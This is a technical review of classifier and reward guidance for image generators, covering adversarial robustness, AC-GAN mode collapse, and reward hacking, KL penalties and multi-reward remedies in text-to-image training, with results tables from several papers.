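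The estimate is an average of the clean pictures that could lie behind the noise, so it can be blurry at high noise levels. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that scoring this average is different from averaging the pictures' scores. If half the possible pictures show a corgi on the left and half show one on the right, each deserves a high score, but their average shows two faint corgis and may get a low score from an ordinary classifier.

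To get the gradient with respect to x_t, the sampler has to pass it back through the denoiser, which takes a lot of memory. It also filters the gradient. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2024), in *DiffAug*, prove that for a perfect denoiser this step multiplies the gradient by

Cov(possible clean pictures) / σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose σ is 0.5, and the possible clean pictures vary in head shape with variance 0.1 but hardly vary along some pattern of static, with variance 0.0001. If these are principal directions of the covariance, the filter multiplies the gradient by 0.4 along the first and 0.0004 along the second. Guidance then mostly changes things that differ between plausible pictures.

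Sastry and colleagues also gave a noise-aware classifier the one-step estimate alongside the noisy image. On ImageNet, FID improved from 5.44 to 5.24, with precision and recall unchanged. The gain was clearer on CIFAR-10, where FID improved from 2.81 to 2.34 and average coverage within each class rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

### Averaging gradients over steps

The one-step estimate still leaves the direction of guidance changing from step to step. Vaeth and colleagues smooth it with a moving average:

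new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × current gradient

The average starts at zero, and they deliberately leave out the usual correction for this. The weights therefore add up to only 63% after 100 steps and 98% after 400, the number of steps in their diffusion process. This weakens guidance at the start, when the picture is nearly all noise and the gradient is least reliable.

Averaging makes the gradient more stable by construction, so stability alone is weak evidence that the direction is right. For example, a gradient that always pointed toward the same irrelevant feature would be perfectly stable.

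An earlier experiment in *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with artificial pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. The ordinary classifier was 99.2% accurate on clean pictures but 26.65% accurate on noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its guidance at each step was almost at right angles to its guidance at the previous step, as random directions would be. The researchers tried the one-step estimate and Adam, an optimisation method that averages gradients and rescales them by their recent size.

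| Guiding classifier | Pictures classified as the target | FID against the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware | 62 of 64 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 10 of 64 | 126.5 |
| Ordinary, Adam | 10 of 64 | 127.5 |
| Ordinary, one-step estimate | 25 of 64 | 103.3 |
| Ordinary, both | 55 of 64 | 24.3 |

Adam alone made the ordinary classifier's gradients more stable but did not improve the pictures. It helped only after the one-step estimate made the gradients informative. Applying both changes to the noise-aware classifier made its results worse, with 50 of 64 pictures classified as the target. The difference between FIDs of 24.3 and 26.6 means little with only 64 pictures, but the gap between either and 126.5 is too large to dismiss.

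Each classifier in this experiment judged the pictures it had guided, so the ordinary classifier's low count means that guidance failed even to raise that classifier's own score. A user could at least have noticed this kind of failure from the score.

The later CelebA experiment was much larger, with 50,176 pictures for each setting. Without either remedy, guidance from the ordinary classifier disrupted sampling so badly that it produced no usable pictures. With the one-step estimate and the moving average, it gave the best FID against female faces, 13.9, ahead of the noise-aware classifier. In a similar test with three kinds of ball, guidance raised the share classified as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and lowered FID against real baseball pictures from 155.2 to 18.5. The drop in class-specific FID is useful evidence because it isn't measured with the steering classifier.

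On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs, the steering classifier labelled over 99% of 1,024 guided pictures as female. Vaeth and colleagues observed that the guidance had shifted male faces slightly towards features the classifier associates with women. The 99% could therefore include faces that a person would still call male.

### Off-the-shelf classifiers and smoothness

Using a network trained on clean data to guide a diffusion model is called training-free guidance, because nobody trains a classifier for the purpose. Ready-made networks exist for many attributes, including the layout of a face, the style of a picture and its match to a caption. Shen and colleagues tested the approach by guiding an ImageNet generator towards "indigo bird" with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. In both of the runs they plot, the classifier's loss fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly. One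 run produced the intended result, but the other failed even though its loss also reached a low level. Unlike in the experiment with the sports balls, the steering score did not reveal the failure.

They attribute such failures to a lack of smoothness. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L × d. A small L means that tiny changes to the picture can't change the score much. Shen and colleagues prove that adding noise and averaging makes a classifier smoother. If a loss never exceeds C, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is Lipschitz with

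L = C √(2/π) / σ

or about 0.8 C/σ. More noise gives a smaller L. They conclude that noise-aware classifiers are less prone to adversarial gradients, meaning gradients that reduce the loss without moving the picture towards the intended class.

The proof supports this less strongly than it seems to. It applies to an exact average over noise, but a noise-aware classifier is a network trained on separate noisy examples, and its scores need not be as smooth as that average. The bound is also too loose to rule out a large effect from small changes spread over a whole picture. Changing each of the 196,608 numbers in a 256 by 256 picture by 0.01 moves the picture a distance of 4.4. Even at σ = 1, the bound allows this to change the loss by 3.5 C, which is more than the loss's full range. Goodfellow and colleagues exploited the way such tiny changes add up.

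Their visual test is more direct. They started from a random background and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, with no diffusion model to keep the picture realistic. The noise-aware classifier received a lower noise level at each step, as it would during sampling. For the classes "cock" and "goldfinch", gradients from this classifier and from an adversarially robust one produced pictures that resembled the birds. Gradients from the ordinary ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. The test shows only two classes, but it removes the generator's contribution, which normally makes it hard to tell how much the classifier contributed to a good picture.

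Shen and colleagues propose two changes to training-free guidance. The first, random augmentation, averages the gradient over several altered copies of the one-step estimate, for example shifted, resized, recoloured or with a part cut out. A pattern that fools the classifier only in one exact position has less effect on this average, while a bird is still recognisable after a small shift. Averaging over noisy copies would do the same but would need impractically many. With 10 altered copies, the gradients of the ordinary ResNet-50 began to show the bird's colour and shape.

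The second change adjusts the size of each guidance step. It multiplies the gradient g by

‖ε‖ / ‖g‖²

where ε is the denoiser's noise prediction. The step is then longer where the gradient is small, which helps when the unguided picture is far from what the user wants. For instance, a face generator whose pictures mostly faced right did not turn them left with ordinary steps, but did with adjusted ones.

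They added both changes to FreeDoM, an existing training-free method, and tested it on faces with 1,000 conditions of each kind. Distance measures how far the picture is from the condition, so lower is better in every column.

| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with both changes | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the face | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
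| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

The advantage over the best competing method was sometimes small. For text, another method had already reached a distance of 10.78. The table also doesn't show how much each change contributed.

For text guidance on ImageNet, Shen and colleagues steered with one version of CLIP and measured the match between picture and caption with a larger version, to reduce the risk of rewarding adversarial pictures. Their method had a CLIP score of 27.7, compared with 25.9 for FreeDoM, though the two versions of CLIP may still share mistakes. No method reliably followed instructions about position, such as "left to" or "below". Shen and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of CLIP, in which case smoother gradients can't fix it.

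Shen and colleagues left out random augmentation when they guided a model of human movement, because they calculated the score with an explicit formula for the distance to a target and to obstacles. Adversarial gradients were not an obvious problem with that formula. For learned scorers, they say only training removes the problem completely.

### Training the classifier against attacks

Adversarial training addresses this problem by training the classifier on adversarial examples made with its own current gradient, each with its correct label. Suppose a faint pattern distinguishes two dog breeds in the training photographs, but a change of distance 0.2 can replace one breed's pattern with the other's. An attacker allowed changes of up to 0.5 can make this pattern point to the wrong breed every time, so relying on it increases the training loss. The shape of the dog's head would take a much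 larger change to alter, so it remains a useful clue.

Classifiers trained in this way tend to have perceptually aligned gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use this term when changing a picture to raise a class's probability adds features that people associate with that class. They say that no quantitative measure of this property exists and judge it by looking at strongly altered pictures.

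Ganz and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether aligning a classifier's gradients makes it robust. They trained classifiers without any attacked pictures and added a penalty when the input gradient pointed away from a chosen direction. That direction came either from a diffusion model or from a simple rule, such as pointing from the current picture to one of the target class. These classifiers withstood some attacks that reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. Alignment and robustness therefore each seem to promote the other, and training can improve a gradient directly when the right direction is roughly known.

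A ready-made robust classifier would not suit diffusion guidance because it has not learned from noisy pictures. Kawar and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of training. For each training picture, their procedure

1. picks a noise level at random and adds that much noise;
2. attacks the noisy picture for up to seven steps, keeping the total change within a distance of 0.5;
3. stops the attack as soon as the classifier gives the wrong answer;
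4. trains the classifier to give the original label to the attacked picture.

The allowed change is small, since a distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the 49,152 numbers in a 128 by 128 picture changes each number by about 0.002. Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on an already noisy picture can overwhelm the classifier at the beginning of training. With early stopping, the attacks become harder as the classifier improves.

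Kawar and colleagues argue that this training prevents arbitrary changes to the gradient, because the attack depends on the gradient and the loss depends on the attack. But the function added to every logit doesn't change the gradient of the loss, which the attack follows, so the attacked pictures and the training loss stay the same. A fine ripple would change the attack, but it could misdirect the attack and might even lower the loss. The case for robust gradients therefore depends on experimental results.

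### Results with robust guidance

Kawar and colleagues compared their classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's, which they call "vanilla" even though it was trained on noisy pictures. The comparison therefore shows what adversarial training adds to noise training, but it doesn't directly test classifiers trained on clean pictures. Both classifiers guided the same conditional generator, which produced 50,000 ImageNet pictures in each setting.

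| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-aware | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with either the standard or the robust classifier halved FID, and adversarial training lowered it by a further 0.12. Robust guidance also gave higher precision and less variety, but this difference may partly reflect the guidance scale. Each classifier was run at the scale that gave its best results, which was twice as large for the robust one. Kawar and colleagues also report precision and recall at equal scales.

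| Scale | Precision, noise-aware | Precision, robust | Recall, noise-aware | Recall, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

At every scale, the robust classifier did at least as well as the noise-aware one on both precision and recall. Equal scales may not give equally strong guidance, since one classifier's gradients can be larger than the other's, so it is fairer to compare settings with the same precision. Both classifiers reached a precision of 0.86, the robust one at scale 2 with a recall of 0.47 and the noise-aware one at scale 4 with a recall of 0.37. Robust guidance therefore kept more variety at the same fidelity, which the comparison at the two best scales does not show.

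The benefit was tiny on CIFAR-10, where the best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the noise-aware one, and 7.67 without guidance.

Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures, with both pictures in each pair made using the same class and random seed. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured robust guidance, 32.4% favoured noise-aware guidance, and the rest were "same". Excluding the "same" answers, robust guidance received about 55% of the votes overall and a majority in 61.5% of pairs, while noise-aware guidance received a majority in 31.5%.

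Survey participants chose which image was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description", so they could pick one because it looked sharper, even if both showed the right class equally well. The survey also used the unequal guidance scales of 1 and 0.5, so stronger guidance may explain some of the preference. The survey is good evidence that people preferred the complete robust setup, but it doesn't measure how much adversarial training raised the attribute rate.

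Gradients from adversarially trained classifiers are still used for other kinds of correction. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to distinguish the intermediate pictures a generator normally produces from those obtained by running real pictures backwards through it. They then use the classifier's gradient to move samples towards the second kind. They train the classifier adversarially to keep its gradients stable and meaningful, and report that their correction models improve FID on small pictures. This shows that robust gradients can improve realism, but it doesn't test whether they add the right content, because the classifier does not represent an attribute chosen by a user.

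### When a robust classifier has learned the wrong attribute

Adversarial training only removes clues that the attacker can change within the permitted distance. Suppose that nearly all the corgi photographs in a training set show grass and few photographs of other breeds do, so that grass predicts the label well. Turning a floor into grass might change half the color values in a 128 by 128 picture by 0.3 each. That is a distance of 47, or 94 times the budget that Kawar and colleagues gave their attacker. The attack can't remove the grass, so a robust classifier can use it as safely as it uses the dog's appearance.

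The gradient for "corgi" would then add grass, possibly very convincing grass. It would be perceptually aligned in the sense that people could recognise what was added, but this would not be the attribute the user wanted. The denoiser would not filter out the grass, because real pictures vary in whether they contain it. Averaging over steps or shifted copies would preserve the error for the same reason.

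Gradients can also be smooth and stable during a deliberate attack. When Collins and colleagues used strong enough guidance to make their natural-looking but mislabelled pictures, the attacks succeeded much more often and the classifier's gradient shrank smoothly to zero, as it would in successful ordinary guidance. Monitoring the gradient alone therefore could not distinguish an attack from ordinary guidance.

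Robust training makes it easier to discover that a classifier relies on the wrong attribute. The gradient of a classifier that relies on a faint pattern of static looks like noise to a person. But if a robust dog classifier relies on grass, following its gradient from a random background, as Shen and colleagues did for birds, should produce visible grass without a dog. A person can notice this before anyone uses the classifier to steer a generator.

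## Generators trained against a classifier or reward model

A user who gets grass instead of a corgi with guidance can lower the guidance scale or switch to another classifier, because guidance doesn't change the generator's weights. Training against a classifier does change them, so whatever raised the score during training affects every picture the generator makes afterward.

After training, pictures may lack the attribute, be damaged, or be less varied, and each problem needs its own check. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, show a case that is mostly damage. They trained a text-to-image model on a score for correctly rendered text. When the prompt asked for a storefront with a word written on it, the model produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. These could still score well because the reward covered only the lettering.

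### The auxiliary-classifier GAN

The GAN of Odena and colleagues, in which the discriminator also predicts each picture's class, is called an auxiliary-classifier GAN, or AC-GAN. Its training uses two objectives:

L_S = average log P(real | real picture) + average log P(generated | generated picture)

L_C = average log P(class | real picture) + average log P(class | generated picture)

For a generated picture, "class" means the class the user requested. The discriminator is trained to maximise L_S + L_C, and the generator is trained to maximise L_C − L_S. The generator can't affect the terms about real pictures, so the only part of L_C it can change is the average log-probability of the requested class.

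Suppose a classifier gives a corgi probability of 0.99 to close-ups and 0.6 to distant shots, and real corgi photographs are split evenly between the two. A generator that reproduces this split gets an average log-probability of −0.26, while one that makes only close-ups gets −0.01, so L_C favours dropping the distant shots. This can happen even when the classifier is right, since 0.6 is the correct probability if 40% of such distant shots in the data show another breed. The generator loses diversity, but every close-up it makes still shows a corgi.

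L_S pushes in the other direction. If the generator makes only close-ups, they are twice as common among generated pictures as among real ones, so the best discriminator gives each a one-in-three chance of being real. It would give distant shots a higher chance. Whether the generator collapses depends on which of the two pressures is stronger.

Hou, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, work out what the classification term asks of the generator. They start with the common version of AC-GAN, in which the classifier learns only from real pictures. With a perfect classifier, maximising the average log-probability is the same as minimising

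KL(Q_XY ‖ P_XY) − KL(Q_X ‖ P_X) + H_Q(Y|X)

where P stands for real data and Q for generated data, X for pictures alone and XY for pictures with their labels. H_Q(Y|X) is the entropy of the label given the picture. It is low when each generated picture could belong to only one class, so minimising it moves pictures away from the boundaries between classes.

Hou and colleagues also object to the second term, because its minus sign favours pictures that differ from real ones. But the first term contains the same divergence with a plus sign, so the divergences cancel. The rest of the two terms measures only whether the labels fit the pictures. It is zero for a generator that makes only well-labelled close-ups, so it neither causes nor prevents the collapse, which the entropy term favours.

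The original AC-GAN trains its classifier on generated pictures as well as real ones, and Hou and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the problem. If the generator ever matched the real data exactly, the discriminator could only guess and would give the generator no training signal. Training against the classifier would still reward pictures that are easy to classify, so the generator would move away from the real data again. In a test with three overlapping classes on a line, AC-GAN trained without L_S, the loss for telling real data from generated data, produced almost a single value for each class.

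### Measured collapse in AC-GANs

Odena and colleagues trained 100 AC-GANs on ten ImageNet classes each, because quality fell when one model had to cover more classes. They then classified the generated images with an Inception network that was not used in training. It assigned the requested class, out of 1,000, to 10.1% of the generated images, and the correct class to 81% of real photographs at the same resolution. Most of the generated images therefore seem to have lacked the attribute or shown it too poorly to recognise. Each auxiliary classifier had to separate only ten classes, so it could probably assign an image to the requested class using features that would not be enough to identify that class among 1,000.

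Odena and colleagues measured diversity with MS-SSIM, which scores the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 1, and averaged it over 100 pairs in each class. The average was 0.18 for generated pictures and 0.05 for real ones. In 84.7% of classes, the generated pictures were more varied than those in the least varied real class, which is a lenient standard. Of the classes that did not meet this standard, 74% had an Inception accuracy of 1% or less. They take this as evidence against the common idea that GANs gain quality by losing variety.

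Hou and colleagues trained several class-conditional GANs on CIFAR-100 with four versions of the real-or-generated loss. ADC-GAN is their corrected method.

| Loss | Precision, AC-GAN | Precision, ADC-GAN | Recall, AC-GAN | Recall, ADC-GAN | Coverage, AC-GAN | Coverage, ADC-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Least squares | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
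| Wasserstein | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Hinge | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

With the non-saturating loss, AC-GAN's precision is within 0.01 of ADC-GAN's, but its recall is about a ninth as high, so checking only precision would miss the collapse. Precision also overstates the quality of AC-GAN's individual pictures, since its density is 0.62, compared with 0.85 for ADC-GAN.

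The collapse does not always happen. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 100, AC-GAN with the hinge loss had a recall of 0.65, compared with 0.69 for ADC-GAN, and its precision was slightly higher. With the least-squares loss, AC-GAN's recall on the same data was 0.004.

Hou and colleagues' results on Tiny-ImageNet also show that metrics pooled across classes can miss the problem. AC-GAN's overall FID was 25.02, slightly better than the 26.10 of PD-GAN, which has no separate classifier. But AC-GAN's FID within each class was 99.04, much worse than PD-GAN's 66.23.

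The two papers don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Odena and colleagues tested whether another classifier recognised the requested class, whereas precision doesn't depend on which class was requested. A collapsed AC-GAN could therefore have high precision even if many of its pictures showed the wrong class. Hou and colleagues report an "accuracy" for each method, but it measures how well the discriminator's features classify real pictures, not whether generated pictures show the requested class.

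### The corrected objective

ADC-GAN gives the classifier two labels for every class, such as "real corgi" and "generated corgi". The generator's training then maximises the average of

log C(real, y | x) − log C(generated, y | x)

where C is the classifier's probability, x the generated picture and y the requested class. For a perfect classifier, the two probabilities are p(x,y) and q(x,y), the frequencies of that picture and label in the real and generated data, each divided by p(x) + q(x). The denominators cancel when one subtracts the logarithms, which leaves log p(x,y)/q(x,y). Its average over generated pictures is −KL(Q_XY ‖ P_XY), which reaches its maximum of zero only when the generated pictures and labels match the real ones.

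In the corgi example, a generator that makes only close-ups produces them at twice their real frequency. Each close-up scores log ½, or −0.69, while pictures from a faithful generator score 0. The objective now favours the faithful generator, but the penalty for small omissions is slight, since leaving out the rarest 5% of corgi pictures lowers the score by only −log 0.95, or about 0.05.

On the three overlapping classes, ADC-GAN recovered the real distribution even without the ordinary discriminator. Its results on ImageNet were mixed. With a batch size of 256, it had a better FID (11.65) than BigGAN, a leading GAN (16.36), and ReACGAN, another classifier-based method (13.98). With a batch size of 2,048 and equal training time, it had a worse FID (9.46) than BigGAN (7.89) and ReACGAN (8.23). Hou and colleagues ran each of these settings only once and did not tune them.

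### Two ways to train on a reward

Text-to-image training today usually starts from an already trained diffusion model, or a closely related flow model, and adjusts it to increase a reward. The two main methods are policy gradients and backpropagation through the sampler.

Policy gradients are the reinforcement-learning approach described earlier. Each denoising step draws from a bell curve, so a formula gives the log-probability of the step that the sampler took, and the training update follows

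average of A × Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, prompt)

where θ stands for the generator's weights and A, the advantage, tells how much better the finished picture scored than expected. If A is positive, the update makes every step that led to the picture more likely. The reward can simply be a count of detected objects or a check of spelling.

GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, generates a group of pictures for one prompt and sets

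A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four pictures with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four pictures with rewards of 0.902, 0.904, 0.906 and 0.908. Once nearly all the pictures have the attribute, training can therefore reinforce score differences that don't matter to the user as strongly as it earlier reinforced the attribute.

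GRPO also gives every step in a sequence the same advantage, although some steps matter more than others. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each partly noised picture. This raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, which checks for the objects and arrangements named in the prompt, from 0.20 to 0.98, while GRPO raised it to 0.96. GenEval was also the training reward, so the result shows that the critic improves optimisation, but not whether the pictures improved. The paper warns that a stronger optimiser makes faults in the reward more visible.

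Backpropagation through the sampler requires a reward model with gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient of the reward R is

∇_θ R = (∂R/∂x_0) × (∂x_0/∂θ)

The first factor is the reward model's input gradient, which attackers also use to make adversarial examples. It gives a direction for every pixel, whereas a policy gradient uses only one reward value per picture. The second factor describes how the finished picture x_0 changes with the generator's weights.

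Hong and colleagues report that this difference led Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues to suggest in 2024 that backpropagation makes reward hacking more likely. Earlier results from the two methods support this only weakly. DRaFT, a backpropagation method from 2023, sometimes produced models that had lost diversity and showed visual patterns specific to the reward. But DDPO, the policy-gradient method that Black and colleagues introduced the same year, produced the garbled lettering above the turtles even though its reward supplied no gradient. A policy gradient still favours whichever of the generator's pictures score highest.

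### Structural faults under every reward

Hong and colleagues compared how different rewards fail. They trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: the human-preference model HPS, an object detector, a multimodal model called ORM that judges whether the picture fits the prompt, and the sum of HPS and the detector.

Each model improved on the reward it was trained on but not generally on the others. Training on the detector or on ORM lowered the scores for human preference, aesthetics and image quality. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for composition and agreement with the prompt, and the metrics generally collapsed soon after step 1,200.

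Training against HPS produced pictures with vivid, oversaturated colours, while training against the detector or ORM produced plain scenes centred on the named objects. All four rewards also led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. A detector could find both a person and a bear in that last picture, so it might count the requested objects as present even though the picture is badly damaged.

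Hong and colleagues propose an extra reward, ArtifactReward, to counter such damage. They ask a vision-language model whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. They refined the question's wording with an automatic search on about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher than the faulty one in 161 of the 202 pairs described earlier. The best existing model, ImageReward, did so in 133, and two others more often scored the faulty picture higher. ArtifactReward may do worse on other kinds of picture, because its question was tuned on pictures like these.

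They then trained the models again with ArtifactReward added. GPT-4o judged the results on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge, such as a request for traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The scores below are for the larger Janus-Pro model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
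| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training against HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic and less consistent with the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above the starting model's level but only partly restored consistency. WISE doesn't measure diversity, and neither does ArtifactReward, which scores one picture at a time.

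Hong and colleagues conclude that none of the existing rewards reduces artefacts, because the ArtifactReward score did not meaningfully rise when they trained on the other rewards. GPT-4o's scores only partly support this. In the smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, every reward raised the realism score, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481. In the larger one, ORM and the combined reward raised it slightly. However, a picture can look more realistic overall and still have a distorted hand, and all these comparisons used models as judges.

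### A reward that kept rising

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, built a reward model from the internal features of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a text-to-image model with about 8 billion parameters, and trained it on people's choices between pairs of pictures. They then used it to train the same generator with a version of GRPO. A second run used HPSv3 as the reward model instead, a newer version of HPS trained on the same preference data. Both runs had a KL penalty. Every 60 steps, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash rated pictures for 2,048 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

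The average DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. DiT-Reward converts a difference d between two scores into a preference probability of 1/(1 + e^−d). Taken at face value, a gain of 6 points means that people would prefer the new picture 99.75% of the time. The outside judges' ratings rose much less. Averaged over the 18 checkpoints up to step 1,080, GPT-5's rating was 7.41 for the DiT-Reward run and 7.18 for the HPSv3 run, compared with 7.29 for the starting model. Gemini's ratings were 7.02 and 6.61, compared with 6.53 for the starting model.

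In the DiT-Reward run, the reward kept rising after both judges' ratings had peaked. Yang and colleagues saw reward hacking in the images at a similar stage in both runs, which they mark at step 1,020. They judged this by eye, so the exact step means little, but the ratings had already stopped improving by then.

All three failures appeared. Faces and objects became rigid and turned to face the viewer, and invented details accumulated. The outputs converged on a few favoured styles and followed their prompts less closely. The two reward models had different effects, although they were trained on the same human preferences. HPSv3 exaggerated saturation and contrast and sometimes distorted shapes. DiT-Reward kept the overall structure better but led to muted colours and unrequested faces. The DiT-Reward run scored higher on realism than the HPSv3 run at every checkpoint, but about 0.1 lower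 on average for agreement with the prompt.

This last result seems at odds with Hong and colleagues' finding that HPS training weakened agreement with the prompt, but the experiments used different generators and different versions of HPS. Yang and colleagues also compared two trained models with each other, so HPSv3's advantage doesn't show that it prevented a decline.

### KL penalties

The most common remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. As shown earlier, training with a penalty of strength β aims at a tilted distribution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each picture by exp(R/β), where R is the reward. Yang and colleagues used β = 0.01, so each extra point of reward would multiply a picture's relative probability by e^100. GRPO rescales the rewards, which changes this figure, and training stops long before it reaches the tilted distribution.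 Still, with a penalty this weak, the target is probably far beyond the point where hacking starts, which fits what happened at step 1,020.

*Explicit Critic Guidance* reports that a KL penalty mainly slows the rise in reward. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their pictures showed similar reward hacking. The comparison is by eye, with no count of hacked pictures.

He and colleagues disagree. They describe the ordinary KL penalty as effective against both reward hacking and loss of diversity. But they object that the penalty grows as the generator improves, until it dominates training, and that it discourages good pictures that the starting model would rarely have produced.

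Both claims can be true, because one compares models at equal reward and the other concerns where a penalised model ends up after training. A strong penalty may keep the reward below the level at which hacking appears, but it may not help once a model reaches that level. In the earlier worked example, genuine outputs scored 0.90 and classifier errors 0.99. Any generator whose average score is 0.98 must produce at least 89% errors, whether or not its training included a KL penalty. When only errors can raise the score further, the practical remedy is to stop training earlier.

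A developer should compare penalised and unpenalised models at the same reward as well as after the same number of training steps. A comparison by steps alone may make the penalty seem to prevent damage that it only delays.

### Several rewards at once

A second remedy is to train on several rewards, so that a picture has to score well on all of them. If two reward models each overrate one picture in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both overrate only one picture in a million. The benefit disappears for errors they share. It also weakens if training adds the scores, because a large gain on one can offset a loss on another.

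*Explicit Critic Guidance* found that adding HPS to GenEval as a training reward kept the requested objects and produced richer, more natural scenes than GenEval alone. Reward hacking was milder and started later, but shortcuts could still take over after enough training, so the paper also recommends early stopping. The attribute was already present with GenEval alone, and adding HPS helped with the damage and plain scenes.

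Combining rewards slows progress on each one. When trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.92 on GenEval, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward. On HPS it reached 0.313 instead of 0.364. The lower scores are no loss if the last few points of a reward come from exploiting its errors, but these figures don't establish whether they did.

The rewards also have different scales. The critic in this method shares one network across all the rewards but has a separate output for each. In a test on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing these outputs with a single one lowered GenEval from 0.50 to 0.42 and HPS from 0.344 to 0.314. So part of the benefit of using several rewards depends on how the training method combines them.

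Hong and colleagues are less optimistic about combining rewards. On the WISE scores above, HPS and the detector together beat either one alone on all three measures, but the pictures still had oversaturated colours and structural faults, and training remained biased towards gains in HPS. One would expect this if the two rewards share an error. Neither reliably penalised the faulty pictures in the 202 pairs, so adding them together does little to discourage faults. ArtifactReward helped because it measures something the other rewards left out.

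### Penalising only the suspicious pictures

GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty to about 10% of the pictures in each batch. Their reasoning is that a picture whose high reward is deserved needs no penalty. To find the others, they compare the training reward with two further reward models, an aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, which take no direct part in the reward. For each picture they compute

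U = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two)

Suppose a picture of a shop sign scores higher than 95% of the batch on spelling but only 30% on average on the other two. Its U is 0.65, and it probably gets the penalty. If the average on the other two were 80% instead, its U would be 0.15 and it would probably avoid the penalty.

The gate detects disagreement, which is only a rough sign of error. A correctly spelled sign on a plain wall may deserve its spelling reward and still get a high U because it is dull. The gate also misses a damaged picture if the other two models score it highly. Hong and colleagues' tests on 202 pairs of pictures give some reason to worry about this. The aesthetic scorer they tested gave the faulty picture the higher score in 118 pairs, and ImageReward did so in 62. If both of the other models make such errors,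 attractive but distorted pictures may pass the gate.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back progress. Small permitted moves can then add up to a large one, as with the repeated rounds of tilting described earlier, and protection depends mainly on the gate selecting the right pictures.

He and colleagues report that penalising this small share was enough to prevent reward hacking, and that GARDO did better than ordinary training on metrics it had not optimised, without slowing training. If so, most pictures don't need the ordinary penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance* suggests a harder test, comparing the two methods' pictures once both have reached the same training reward.

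### Diversity terms

None of these remedies directly rewards variety. A KL penalty discourages collapse because dropping most of the starting model's outputs moves the generator far from that model, but a weak penalty allows a good deal of collapse. Adding more reward models may not help, since each one scores one picture at a time. Hong and colleagues mention one exception from Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, a reward for diversity and fairness that depends on the distribution of the outputs.

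GARDO's third component increases the advantage of a picture that both scores well and differs from the others in its group, but never by enough to change the advantage's sign. An unusual picture with a low reward gets no increase. Suppose a group contains three high-scoring close-ups of a corgi and one equally high-scoring distant shot. Plain GRPO would treat the four alike, whereas GARDO gives the distant shot more weight.

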